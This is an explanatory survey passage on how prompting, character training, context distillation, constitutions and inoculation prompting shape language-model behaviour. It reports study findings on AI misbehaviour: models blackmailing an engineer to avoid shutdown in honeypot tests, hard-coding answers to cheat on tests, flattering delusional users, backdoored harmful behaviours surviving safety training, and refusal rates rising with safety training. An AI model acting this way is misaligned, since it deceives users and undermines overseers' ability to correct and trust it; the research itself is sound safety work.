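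A prompt is easier to correct in part because people can read it. In one of Biddulph and Carroll's tasks, the flawed reward favoured agreeing with delusional ideas, but only for users who trusted AI uncritically. GEPA's prompts often described such exploits explicitly. The researchers told a language model which exploit to look for and had it delete those passages. Performance fell on the flawed reward and rose on the intended one, and the useful instructions stayed in place. Had the exploit been trained into the weights, restoring an older copy would have removed the useful learning as well. However, editing the prompt can remove only what the prompt introduced, so if the model already tends to flatter users, that tendency remains in the weights.

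## Robustness: trained behaviour against prompted behaviour

Prompting and training can work equally well on ordinary requests but differ in how well the behaviour persists when a user asks the model to behave differently halfway through a conversation, or when another developer fine-tunes it for a new job. Researchers measure robustness by deliberately creating such conditions and checking how much of the behaviour remains.

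The most direct comparison of trained and prompted behaviour comes from work on personality. Lambert uses the term character training for the part of an assistant's training that shapes its personality, values and manner. Anthropic and OpenAI do this but have published few details. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) presents a version with public code and data.

### Training a persona

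Maiya and colleagues wrote constitutions for 11 personas, each a list of about ten first-person statements. Some personas differed mainly in style, such as the sarcastic, poetic and nonchalant ones. Others involved values, including a loving persona and a misaligned one that disguises harmful advice as help. The researchers trained every persona into three small assistants: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

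A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, first answered a set of requests with the constitution in its system prompt. The small model answered the same requests without the constitution. DPO then trained the small model to prefer the teacher's answers to its own. The training examples left out the system prompt, as in context distillation.

Next, the model produced more training data by writing about itself. It gave 10,000 answers to ten prompts, such as a request for a long Wikipedia-style biography, and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. SFT on these texts was meant to teach the model details that the constitution leaves out. The nonchalant Llama, for example, wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

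To measure how far the personality had changed, Maiya and colleagues gave the model pairs of traits from a list of about 150, told it to adopt one without revealing which, and had a judge infer the choice from the answer. Before training, the average correlation between the three models' trait rankings was 0.44. After training on the loving persona, it was 0.87. The models also chose traits opposed to a constitution less often after training, although the constitutions described only the behaviour the researchers wanted.

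### Instructions to drop the role

In the main robustness test, the models answered 500 requests in character. They then answered the same requests with one of eight instructions added at the end, such as to stop role-playing or to reply in a neutral style. The researchers used a small classifier, trained on ordinary in-character answers, to identify the persona. They compared full character training with DPO alone, with a system prompt containing the constitution, and with activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations.

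Prompted models often reverted to the manner of a generic assistant. Steering was much more robust on Llama and Gemma but did poorly on Qwen. Full character training had the best average score across the models, ahead of DPO alone.

However, the eight instructions do not all test the same thing. Some ask the model to respond as it normally would. This tells a prompted model to drop the persona, but the persona is a trained model's normal manner, so a trained model that stays in character may be obeying. Other instructions ask for a neutral style, and a trained model that stays sarcastic is ignoring a reasonable request. The published scores average over all eight instructions, so they mix a change in the model's default behaviour with a possible loss of obedience.

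The system prompt could also have been stronger. It was a template written for the teacher, and it didn't tell the model to stay in character when a user asks it to stop. It came before the user's message, while the contrary instruction came at the end. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) suggests that this order matters. The paper tested ways to keep a model from expressing a concept when the user tells it to ignore its system prompt. Steering was much more robust than a system prompt placed before the user's message, but only about as robust as one placed after it. Telling the model to ignore its system prompt worked better on larger models, apparently because they are better at following instructions. The result may not carry over to current assistants, because training a model to give the system prompt priority should reduce this weakness.

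In a further test, Maiya and colleagues began with an answer from the original model, in its ordinary assistant's voice, and had the trained model continue after the user wrote "Tell me more". The table shows the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy for which 1 is perfect, and the results of a separate test in which a judge chose the more coherent of two answers.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
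|---|---|---|---|
| Persona recognised in the follow-up, DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Persona recognised in the follow-up, full training | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Full training judged more coherent than prompting | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Full training judged more coherent than steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| Full training judged more coherent than DPO only | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

The follow-up test had no prompted model, so it can't compare training with prompting. The rise from 0.79 to 0.95 shows only the benefit of training on the model's own reflections. In the coherence results, which include both methods, training clearly did better than prompting on Llama and Qwen, but its lead on Gemma was only about one standard error. Maiya and colleagues think this is because Gemma exaggerates its personas less when prompted.

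They also warn that using models as classifiers and judges may introduce bias and circularity, and recommend adding human raters. GLM 4.5 Air both wrote the training answers and judged coherence, so it may have favoured answers that resembled its own.

### Activation steering

Activation steering leaves the weights alone and needs no extra text in the prompt. To make a steering vector, a developer typically records a model's activations when it shows a trait and when it does not, then subtracts one average from the other. While the model writes, the program adds this vector v to the activations h in one or more layers:

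$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where α sets the strength. The program adds the vector whatever the user writes, which probably explains why steering can survive instructions to drop a role. But it also adds the vector when the trait is out of place. Asked about vaccines, a steered sarcastic Llama produced capital letters and an enormous hyphenated word. The right strength is hard to find, too. Maiya and colleagues had to set α by hand to 0.7 for Llama, 4 for Qwen and 525 for Gemma.

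*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared steering with prompting on Llama 3.1 8B across 50 behaviours. Steering scored slightly higher for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9 out of 100) but far lower for impersonating public figures such as Marie Curie (51.4 against 89.1). A steering vector can strengthen a general tendency, but it seems unable to supply the facts and vocabulary needed to impersonate a particular person. Steering also reduced average coherence to 49, compared with about 88 for prompting. As steering strength increased, coherence fell steadily, while expression of the trait rose at first and then fell.

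### Trained personas in other settings

The trained personas are less robust when the format changes. *Character trained models can struggle to generalise* tested the released models for ten of the personas and closely reproduced the original scores in chat, at 0.86 to 0.94. When the models worked as agents, using tools to complete a task and send an email, the same classifier scored their emails between 0.29 and 0.55.

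This is still well above the 0.09 expected from guessing, and full training did better than DPO alone. Part of the drop may come from the classifier, which had learned to recognise the personas from chat answers. The models may also have expressed their personas less in emails because a plain style suited the task. The experiment did not test a prompted persona, so it shows a limit of this training but not that a prompt would have done better.

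Some trained personas are shallow even in conversation. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, gave models the personas of ten historical figures and five generic characters from the past. They inserted a false claim that the character would have believed, such as Darwin's statement that an invisible aether carries light. The user then said that many experts disagreed and asked whether the model was sure.

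After SFT on 300 in-character answers, Llama 3.3 70B defended such claims only 14% of the time, often retracting the claim while still speaking as the character. After the longer Open Character Training procedure, it defended them 62% of the time. For Qwen 3 8B, the figures were 17% and 42%. The longer procedure uses much more training data, which may explain part of the gap. Training covers a wide range of interventions, and a small SFT run can leave a persona nearly as easy to dislodge as a prompt does.

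Sturgeon and colleagues also used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to measure how true the model represented each claim to be. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, SFT raised the scores of the period beliefs by 0.05 and character training by 0.12. Both shifts are small, and they caution that the probes may measure how plausible a statement sounds.

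### Reinforcement learning on beneficial traits

Staying in character is a narrow test, since developers usually care more about whether a model remains honest and safe. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) trained a model for 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about serious risks. A language model wrote conversations in 12 domains, from medicine to creative writing, with grading criteria for each. The researchers replaced 5% of a normal reinforcement-learning mix with these conversations, then compared the resulting model with one trained from the same starting point, with the same amount of computing, on the normal mix alone.

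The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations of alignment, safety and health advice, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant. The average gain was 3.6 points on the 16 evaluations drawn from real use of OpenAI's products.

The effects of training also carried over to other subjects. When all the trait conversations were about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations in other areas. Its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Its score on a general measure of misalignment rose from 0.84 to 0.88, a change small enough to be chance.

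Some of the improvement came from refusing more often. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore also compared the models only on cases where neither refused. The trait-trained model scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, seven of these evaluations measured the trained traits. Across the other 13, the average gain was about 0.06, and the two models scored nearly the same on tests of scheming and deceptive reasoning.

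The researchers also trained a control model on the same conversations, but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the model trained with the trait reward improved significantly on seven. The conversations alone therefore do not explain the improvement. The control also used reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not show whether SFT on good answers to the same conversations would have worked as well.

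### Harmful prompts

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested how well the behaviour persisted by placing persona prompts before the conversations in five health and mental-health evaluations. Two of the prompts encouraged harmful answers, and one encouraged careful medical advice. The table gives average scores, where higher is better.

| Persona prompt | Normal training | With trait data |
|---|---|---|
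| none | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| harmful medical persona | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| harmful mental-health persona | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| helpful medical persona | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The harmful medical prompt lowered the normal model's score by 64% but the trait-trained model's by only 26%. The helpful prompt raised both scores by about 0.09. The training therefore seems to have made the model more resistant to harmful prompts without making it less responsive to prompts in general. This is closer to what a developer wants than a persona that persists whatever the user asks.

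The helpful prompt also raised the normal model to 0.483, above the 0.455 that the trait-trained model reached without a prompt. So without a harmful prompt, a prompt written for medical conversations improved these scores more than the training did, and using both worked best. The advantage of training appeared under harmful prompts. Jagadeesh and colleagues did not combine a helpful prompt with a harmful one, so it is unclear how much the helpful prompt would have protected the normal model.

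### Later fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is a harder test because it changes the weights that hold the trained behaviour. Training on a narrow set of bad answers can also make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned a trait-trained model and a comparison model on bad medical advice. Both got worse at health tasks, the trait-trained model slightly less so. On three broader alignment evaluations, the trait-trained model's scores fell by 0.08, 0.07 and 0.16, and the comparison model's fell by 0.36, 0.46 and 0.27.

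This large difference is weaker evidence than the results with prompts, because the comparison model had not gone through reinforcement learning. A long run of reinforcement learning on the normal mix might have given the same protection. The researchers acknowledge this and call the evidence preliminary. The control with a general helpfulness reward does not settle the question, because they used it to test improvement on the evaluations, not resistance to fine-tuning.

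Trained behaviour can also be fragile. According to *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), earlier studies found that fine-tuning on a very small number of harmful examples could undo a model's safety training. One proposed reason is that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, so the model learns to begin with a refusal but little else changes. A small shift in how the answer begins can then bring back the old behaviour. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that harmless data can weaken safety training too. A developer who fine-tunes a model for an ordinary task may therefore undo some of its safety training by accident.

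*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes a theory that compares this effect to elasticity. In the theory, each dataset a model has learned from pulls it back towards the behaviour in that dataset, with a force

$$F \propto |D| \cdot \Delta \mathrm{KL},$$

where |D| is the size of the dataset and ΔKL is the change in the model's KL divergence from it. Pretraining data vastly outnumber the examples used for alignment, so the theory predicts that further fine-tuning will tend to return a model to its pretrained behaviour. OpenAI's result does not refute this. The trait-trained model also got worse, and the researchers tried only one kind of harmful data. They recommend tests with longer fine-tuning and other families of models.

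A developer can put a system prompt back after fine-tuning, but the altered weights may respond to it differently. If fine-tuning weakens a trained behaviour, restoring it may take more training, though not necessarily from scratch. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* reports that models regained weakened safe behaviour much faster than they had first learned it.

Unwanted behaviour can persist too. *Beyond Safe Data* also cites work in which researchers deliberately trained hidden harmful behaviours into models, and these behaviours survived SFT, RLHF and training on adversarial examples. Jagadeesh and colleagues warn that methods for entrenching a good persona could also lock in a bad one.

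## Training a written instruction into the weights

A developer with a prompt that works well can train its effect into the weights without collecting judgements or building a reward model. This method is called context distillation, and it uses the prompted model as the teacher and an unprompted copy as the student. In the invented example about metric units, the student should use them in 95% of its answers even though its prompt doesn't mention units.

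### Context distillation

Askell and colleagues tried this in 2021 with a prompt of 4,600 words. It contained 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers had written it without tuning it to any test. The model could process 8,192 tokens at once, and the prompt left room for only about 1,500 of them. To free that space, the researchers trained the model to minimise

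$$L(\theta) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big),$$

where C is the prompt, X is some other text and $p_0$ is the original model.

The method used existing texts, half from ordinary pretraining data and half from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, so no model had to generate any. The 52-billion-parameter teacher processed the prompt followed by each text. At every position, the program stored the probabilities of the 50 most likely next tokens and the total probability of all the others. Student models of every size then learned to reproduce these probabilities without the prompt.

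The distilled models behaved much like the prompted ones. Both produced less toxic text than the plain model, by similar amounts at the larger sizes. Contractors who chatted with the models preferred the prompted version about 53% of the time, which Askell and colleagues treat as weak evidence that distillation lost something.

### Training on the student's own answers

In later versions of context distillation, the teacher usually writes answers with the prompt in its context, and the student trains only on those answers. A teacher prompted to use metric units rarely writes "About 289 miles", so a student that later starts an answer this way has had little training in how to continue it.

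Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, have the student write the answers instead:

1. The student answers a request x without the prompt c.
2. The teacher processes the prompt, the request and the student's answer, and gives its own probabilities for the next token at each position.
3. The program measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's at each position, counting only the tokens that the student considers most likely.
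4. It averages these differences over the answer and updates the student's weights to reduce them.

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}(q_t\,\|\,p_t)\right],$$

where T is the number of tokens in the answer, $q_t$ is the unprompted student's distribution over the t-th token, and $p_t$ is the prompted teacher's. The outer average runs over requests and the student's own answers.

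The teacher can be a larger model or a frozen copy of the student. Having the teacher share the student's weights as they changed during training worked badly. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, accuracy was 18.8% with this kind of teacher and 53.9% with a frozen one.

Askell and colleagues use forward KL divergence, which puts the teacher first, while Ye and colleagues use reverse KL, which puts the student first. Forward KL mainly penalises the student for assigning low probability to answers that are likely under the teacher, and reverse KL mainly penalises it for giving answers that are unlikely under the teacher. The choice matters only when the student can't copy the teacher exactly.

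Suppose the teacher answers "465 km" 49% of the time, "about 470 km" 49% and "289 miles" 2%. One student gives each answer a third of the time. Another gives "465 km" 96% of the time and each of the others 2%. Forward KL is 0.32 for the first student and 1.24 for the second, so minimising it favours the first, which covers both good answers but replies in miles a third of the time. Reverse KL is 0.68 for the first and 0.58 for the second, so minimising it favours the second, which gives one good answer almost every time.

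### A target for every token or one score

For a 200-token answer, a reward model returns one number, and GRPO then gives every token the same advantage. If the teacher's targets were stored the way Askell and colleagues stored them, the same answer would have 10,000 probabilities, including many for tokens the student did not write. Most of these add little information because the next word is often obvious. But they show where the student differs from the teacher and which tokens the teacher gives a higher probability there.

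Suppose a student model is about to name a unit and gives "km" a probability of 20% and "miles" 80%. If it samples "miles" and the response gets a low score, training can make "miles" less likely, but the score doesn't show that the unit was the problem. A teacher that gives "km" 95% shows directly which token should be more likely. If these are the only two tokens, forward KL pushes up the "km" logit with a gradient of size 0.75, and reverse KL with one of 0.69.

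This advantage shrinks when the student almost never shows the behaviour. If "km" starts at 0.1%, the push from forward KL is 0.95, but the push from reverse KL is only 0.01, because reverse KL weights each token by the student's own probability. A rare token may also fall outside the list of likely tokens that the program compares. Reinforcement learning has a similar difficulty, since the policy would produce "km" only about once in 1,000 answers.

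The teacher's targets describe only what the prompt already gets the model to do, including its mistakes, whereas a reward can favour an answer that no known prompt would produce.

### When the student beats the prompted model

Ye and colleagues distilled automatically optimised system prompts for medical multiple-choice questions. The table gives percentage accuracy on 500 test questions. Only the second column shows results with the prompt.

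| Model | Original | Original, prompted | Distilled on the teacher's answers | Distilled on the student's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |

Every student was more accurate than its prompted teacher, even though the loss is lowest when the two are identical and does not depend on which answers are correct. The extra accuracy must therefore come from differences between the student and the teacher.

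Ye and colleagues found a similar lead in other experiments, where a model distilled notes on problems it had already tried. They attribute it to training problems that the original model had not seen. The medical student models also trained on extra questions. Sharpening may also help. If a teacher chooses the right option 60% of the time and spreads the rest over three wrong ones, a student that favours the top option more strongly will score higher when the program samples its answers. Reverse KL encourages this, but the students trained with forward KL also beat their teachers, so this kind of sharpening explains at most part of the lead. Chance may account for some of the smaller leads, since the standard error on 500 questions is about two points.

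In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the same medical data and built on the same code, but optimised new prompts for each model. The student models learned from their own answers.

| Model | Original | Original, prompted | Student | Student, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.8 | 79.2 | 77.1 | 75.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.0 | 73.2 | 74.8 | 65.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.4 | 61.4 | 58.9 | 63.8 |
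| Qwen 3 8B | 71.2 | 71.4 | 69.3 | 70.4 |

Here, only the smaller Llama did better after distillation, without the prompt, than the original model did with it. On a second task, recognising harmful content, none of the four models did. The larger Llama reached about 77% after distillation in both papers, though the original scored 72.2% with one paper's prompt and 79.2% with the other's. Perhaps the distilled model mostly learned how to approach this kind of question, which either prompt could teach it. A developer can expect distillation to recover most of a good prompt's benefit, but can't count on it to do better than the prompt.

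### Giving the prompt back

A model that has absorbed a prompt can do worse when it sees the prompt again, as the last column of the table shows. The smaller Llama's score fell from 74.8% to 65.3%, and it gave a wrong answer to 15.7% of the questions it had got right without the prompt. Wang and colleagues tested 14 set-ups across medical questions, harmful content, games and mathematics, and returning the prompt made the student worse in eight of them. In some others the prompt still helped, as with Qwen 2.5, which suggests that the student had not fully absorbed it.

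The drops in performance were often larger in games. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen student won 51.0% of its Sokoban games without the prompt and 32.8% with it. Wang and colleagues also counted individual wins that became losses, but these counts partly reflect chance, because the program sampled moves at random and played each game only once. The question-answering tests didn't have this problem, because the model always chose the most likely token. All the experiments used a single training seed.

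This can happen because the loss compares the teacher only with the student's unprompted answers. It does not constrain what the student does when the prompt is present, so the changed weights may add to the prompt's original effect and push the model's behaviour too far.

Wang and colleagues' remedy adds a second term to the loss:

$$\beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\bar\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c, x)\big).$$

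The bar means that the program treats the student's unprompted probabilities as fixed and moves only the prompted ones towards them. This takes one extra pass through the model per step. Training this way reduced the share of correct answers that the prompt overturned in 12 of the 14 set-ups, and brought the smaller Llama to 74.7% without the prompt and 75.3% with it. But it can also remove a benefit the prompt still has. In a game of crossing a frozen lake, one student's win rate with the prompt fell from 86.5% to 70.1%.

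A developer who distils a prompt and then leaves it in place as a precaution should therefore test the two together.

### Deliberative alignment

*Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how OpenAI used a form of context distillation to teach safety policies to its o-series models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. OpenAI first trained a reasoning model to be helpful, without safety data. For each safety-related request, it put the relevant policy in the system prompt and had the model reason about the policy and answer. A reward model with access to the policy filtered the results. OpenAI then deleted the system prompt and used SFT on the remaining reasoning and answers. Finally, it used reinforcement learning, with the same reward model scoring answers.

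Deliberative alignment uses a reward model, but the model being trained learns the policy's wording through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on chains of thought that often restate the rule and apply it to the case. OpenAI gives the example of an encoded request for an untraceable way to take payments for a pornographic website. With no policy in its prompt, o1 decoded the request, recalled that its policy forbids helping with wrongdoing, and refused. In the reinforcement-learning stage of Constitutional AI, by contrast, the principles reach the model being trained only through a judge's choices.

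The teacher can be a different model from the one being trained. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) has a stronger reasoning model write the chains of thought and trains a weaker one on them.

OpenAI reports that o1 resisted attempts to get around its rules better than GPT-4o did and refused fewer harmless requests. The two models differed in much more than their safety training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of deliberative alignment.

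### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is a public document in which OpenAI describes how its models should behave. For example, a model should help with a business plan for a tobacco company without first demanding an ethical justification. When OpenAI published the first version in 2024, it said it would explore how far models could learn directly from the text. Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* noted this plan as an unusual disclosure.

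OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and says that it is primarily for people. According to OpenAI, no single method teaches everything in the Spec, and instruction following, safety limits and personality often need different techniques. OpenAI says deliberative alignment helps but is "not a complete solution". Parts of the Spec, or internal policies that agree with it, presumably appear in prompts that generate training data and in the instructions of reward models, but OpenAI does not say which passages it uses this way or how often.

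OpenAI measured its models' compliance with the Spec at 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It notes a small bias from judging older models by newer rules. The two later models follow the Spec more closely, but the figures reflect all the differences between the models, so they don't show how much the Spec's text contributed to the improvement.

### Claude's constitution

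Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. According to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), the company had called it the "soul" doc internally. The new constitution replaces the old one's list of separate principles with a long explanation of how Anthropic wants Claude to behave and why.

Anthropic says that Claude uses the constitution to produce several kinds of training data: documents that help it learn the text, conversations where the text might apply, answers that fit its values, and rankings of possible answers. The rankings probably train preference models, though Anthropic says only that they can be used to train future versions of Claude. The constitution mentions stabilising Claude's identity through "training on documents like this one". This suggests that its text is among the training documents, but does not establish how much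 of it a released model is trained on or at what stage. Anthropic also warns that the behaviour training produces can differ from the behaviour it intends.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trains Claude on documents about the constitution, then on high-quality example answers, then with reinforcement learning. Anthropic has applied the paper's techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. The experiments mostly used older or smaller models and "honeypots", fictional situations that offer a model an unethical way to reach its goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

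In one experiment, researchers generated about 10,000 transcripts in which Claude turned down a temptation very similar to those in the tests. Supervised fine-tuning on these transcripts lowered Claude Sonnet 4's rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then generated new transcripts with an extra instruction in the system prompt, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception, and deleted the instruction before training. Training on the new transcripts lowered the rate to about 3%. Claude refused the temptation in both datasets, but with the instruction it more often explained its ethical reasons, so the instruction improved the training data in a way that selecting for the right action did not.

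Data that looked much less like the tests worked with even fewer tokens. In these conversations, a user faced an ethical dilemma and asked Claude for advice. Claude then rewrote each answer with the relevant section of the constitution in its prompt. Training on three million tokens of this data gave a rate of about 1%, the same as training on 85 million tokens of honeypots. Without the rewriting step, the rate was 19%.

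### Documents about the model

Training documents can also describe the desired behaviour directly. Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a base model on generated texts that resemble ordinary pretraining data. Kutasov and colleagues used discussions of the constitution and stories about AI systems that follow it. A large set of these texts reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, measured after a short stage of SFT on chats, although the stories were not about blackmail. Presenting the same information as questions and answers taught the model facts about the constitution less effectively.

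To test whether the effect lasted, the researchers also ran reinforcement learning on several versions of a small Claude model. Versions that had learned from the documents kept their advantage. But the tasks rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect documents to stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating.

Outside Anthropic, *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes a pipeline with the same three parts. The pipeline trains a model first on synthetic documents about a constitution, then on answers that another model wrote with the constitution in its prompt, and finally with GRPO and an AI judge that checks answers against the constitution.

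Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested what happens when later training does not support the documents. They invented a job in which a model chooses ships for trade routes. Some documents described dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and others described dispatchers who maximise profit. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a public base model, on 190 million tokens of one kind of document or the other, then on general chats. They then taught it the job with 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice.

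When the two motives later conflicted, the model trained on text about the charter followed it 90% of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) in the last stage with ones that favoured profit over the charter. After they repeated that stage, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it could still state the rules and endorsed them about as often as before.

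Rules were also harder to teach when the documents described them but the final examples did not demonstrate them. In a separate run, where the examples covered five of the seven rules, documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%. The gain was smaller when the researchers replaced documents that showed models following those two rules with general descriptions.

Baines and colleagues caution that their methods may differ from those of the leading developers. They also deliberately kept the general chat training short, at a tenth of the tokens in the full post-training of OLMo 3, an openly documented model. Still, their results fit Anthropic's if documents mainly influence choices that later training leaves open. Documents raised a Gemma model's compliance with the charter by 34 points when the later training was SFT on the ambiguous examples, and by 8 points when it was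 reinforcement learning on the same job with no chain of thought. When the model could reason first, it sometimes quoted phrases from the charter word for word and then chose the more profitable ship.

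## How prompts used in training affect what is learned

Every training example has a prompt as well as an answer. Context distillation deletes an instruction from the prompt before training so that the model learns to behave as instructed without it. Most other training leaves the prompt in place, sometimes because the developer wants the behaviour only under that prompt. But the model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one prompt can change its answers to all the others.

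### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that spread in this way. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few answers asked for those words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

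The words became even more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found them concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. Nerdy's system prompt partly explains this, since it included an instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language".

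OpenAI had also used a reward signal to train the model to adopt this personality. Staff compared answers to the same tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", and the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. This effect was unintended, as is the tendency of reward models to favour long answers.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it.

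A toy model with two adjustable numbers shows how this can happen. Let

$$P(\text{goblin}) = \sigma(a + b\,s),$$

where s is 1 if the Nerdy prompt is present and 0 if it is not. The number a is a general tendency to mention goblins, and b is an extra tendency under the prompt. Both contribute to the probability when the prompt is present, so rewarding a goblin there raises both by the same amount, and the rise in a carries over to every other prompt.

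For a rare word, the probability is close to $e^{a+bs}$. Adding 0.7 to $a$ alone doubles the rate with and without the prompt. If $b$ also rose by 0.7, the rate under Nerdy would quadruple and the rate elsewhere would double. The nearly equal growth that OpenAI saw suggests that training mostly changed the general tendency, $a$. A real model has billions of weights, and its training may not separate the general tendency from the response to the prompt in this way.

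Reusing the model's answers as training data probably made the habit of mentioning goblins worse. Developers often use answers from reinforcement learning as examples for later SFT, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. If some of these answers came from Nerdy conversations and the system prompt had been removed, OpenAI was accidentally training the model to adopt that personality without the Nerdy prompt. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4.

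OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often. This removed the prompt that had produced most of the mentions but did not change the model's weights. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes address the cause, but they came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. When employees noticed that GPT-5.5 often mentioned goblins in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the company added an instruction against them to the Codex prompt. The instruction applied only to Codex, and OpenAI published a command that lets users who like the goblins start Codex without it.

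### Asking for the unwanted trait

The Nerdy prompt included a request for playfulness, and the model learned to be playful about goblins in general. The training prompt could instead have included an outright request for goblins. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on other traits at about the same time, in separate papers both called *Inoculation Prompting*. In this method, the developer adds a request for the unwanted trait to the training prompts, trains as usual, and leaves out the request when people use the model.

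Tan and colleagues rewrote the answers to school mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on these answers used both Spanish and capitals in ordinary conversations too. The researchers then added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, without changing the answers. When tested without that prompt, the new model almost never spoke Spanish but still often wrote in capitals. When the training prompt was "You always capitalize your responses" instead, the model spoke Spanish and almost never used capitals.

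Tan and colleagues propose that the request makes the trait less surprising, so training has less to change. The toy model can illustrate this if s now indicates whether the training prompt is present. Suppose a starts at −4, which gives Spanish a probability of about 2%, and training continues until the model speaks Spanish 98% of the time under the training prompt, which means a + b = 4.

- Without a special prompt, a has to rise by 8, and the model speaks Spanish 98% of the time everywhere.
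- With a prompt that already produces Spanish 88% of the time, b starts at 6 and a + b at 2. Training needs to add only 2, half of it to a, which ends at −3. Without the prompt, the model speaks Spanish about 5% of the time.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses the same idea with the implied reward used in DPO. If r is the reward that would explain the training answers under a neutral prompt $C_0$, then under an inoculation prompt $C_s$ the reward left to explain is

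$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x, C_s)}{\pi_0(y \mid x, C_0)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before training. In the example, the reward gap between Spanish and English falls from 8β to 2β.

As this account predicts, the meaning of the prompt matters. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code often causes emergent misalignment. The training prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" largely prevented this, and so did a prompt saying that the model's code often has subtle errors. A nearly identical prompt that did not mention errors did not help. Tan and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model to speak Spanish when told "You are Bob", and afterwards that prompt worked as an inoculation against Spanish. The matching experiment, which linked "Alice" to writing in capital letters, worked less well.

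Wichers and colleagues tried the method on four kinds of flawed data: code written to cheat on tests, restaurant ratings with a misleading pattern, flattering answers to mathematics questions, and toxic replies from Reddit. In the coding experiment, every training answer passed the visible test by hard-coding the result. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model still wrote more correct solutions after training than before, presumably because the hard-coded answers taught it Python syntax and how to follow instructions.

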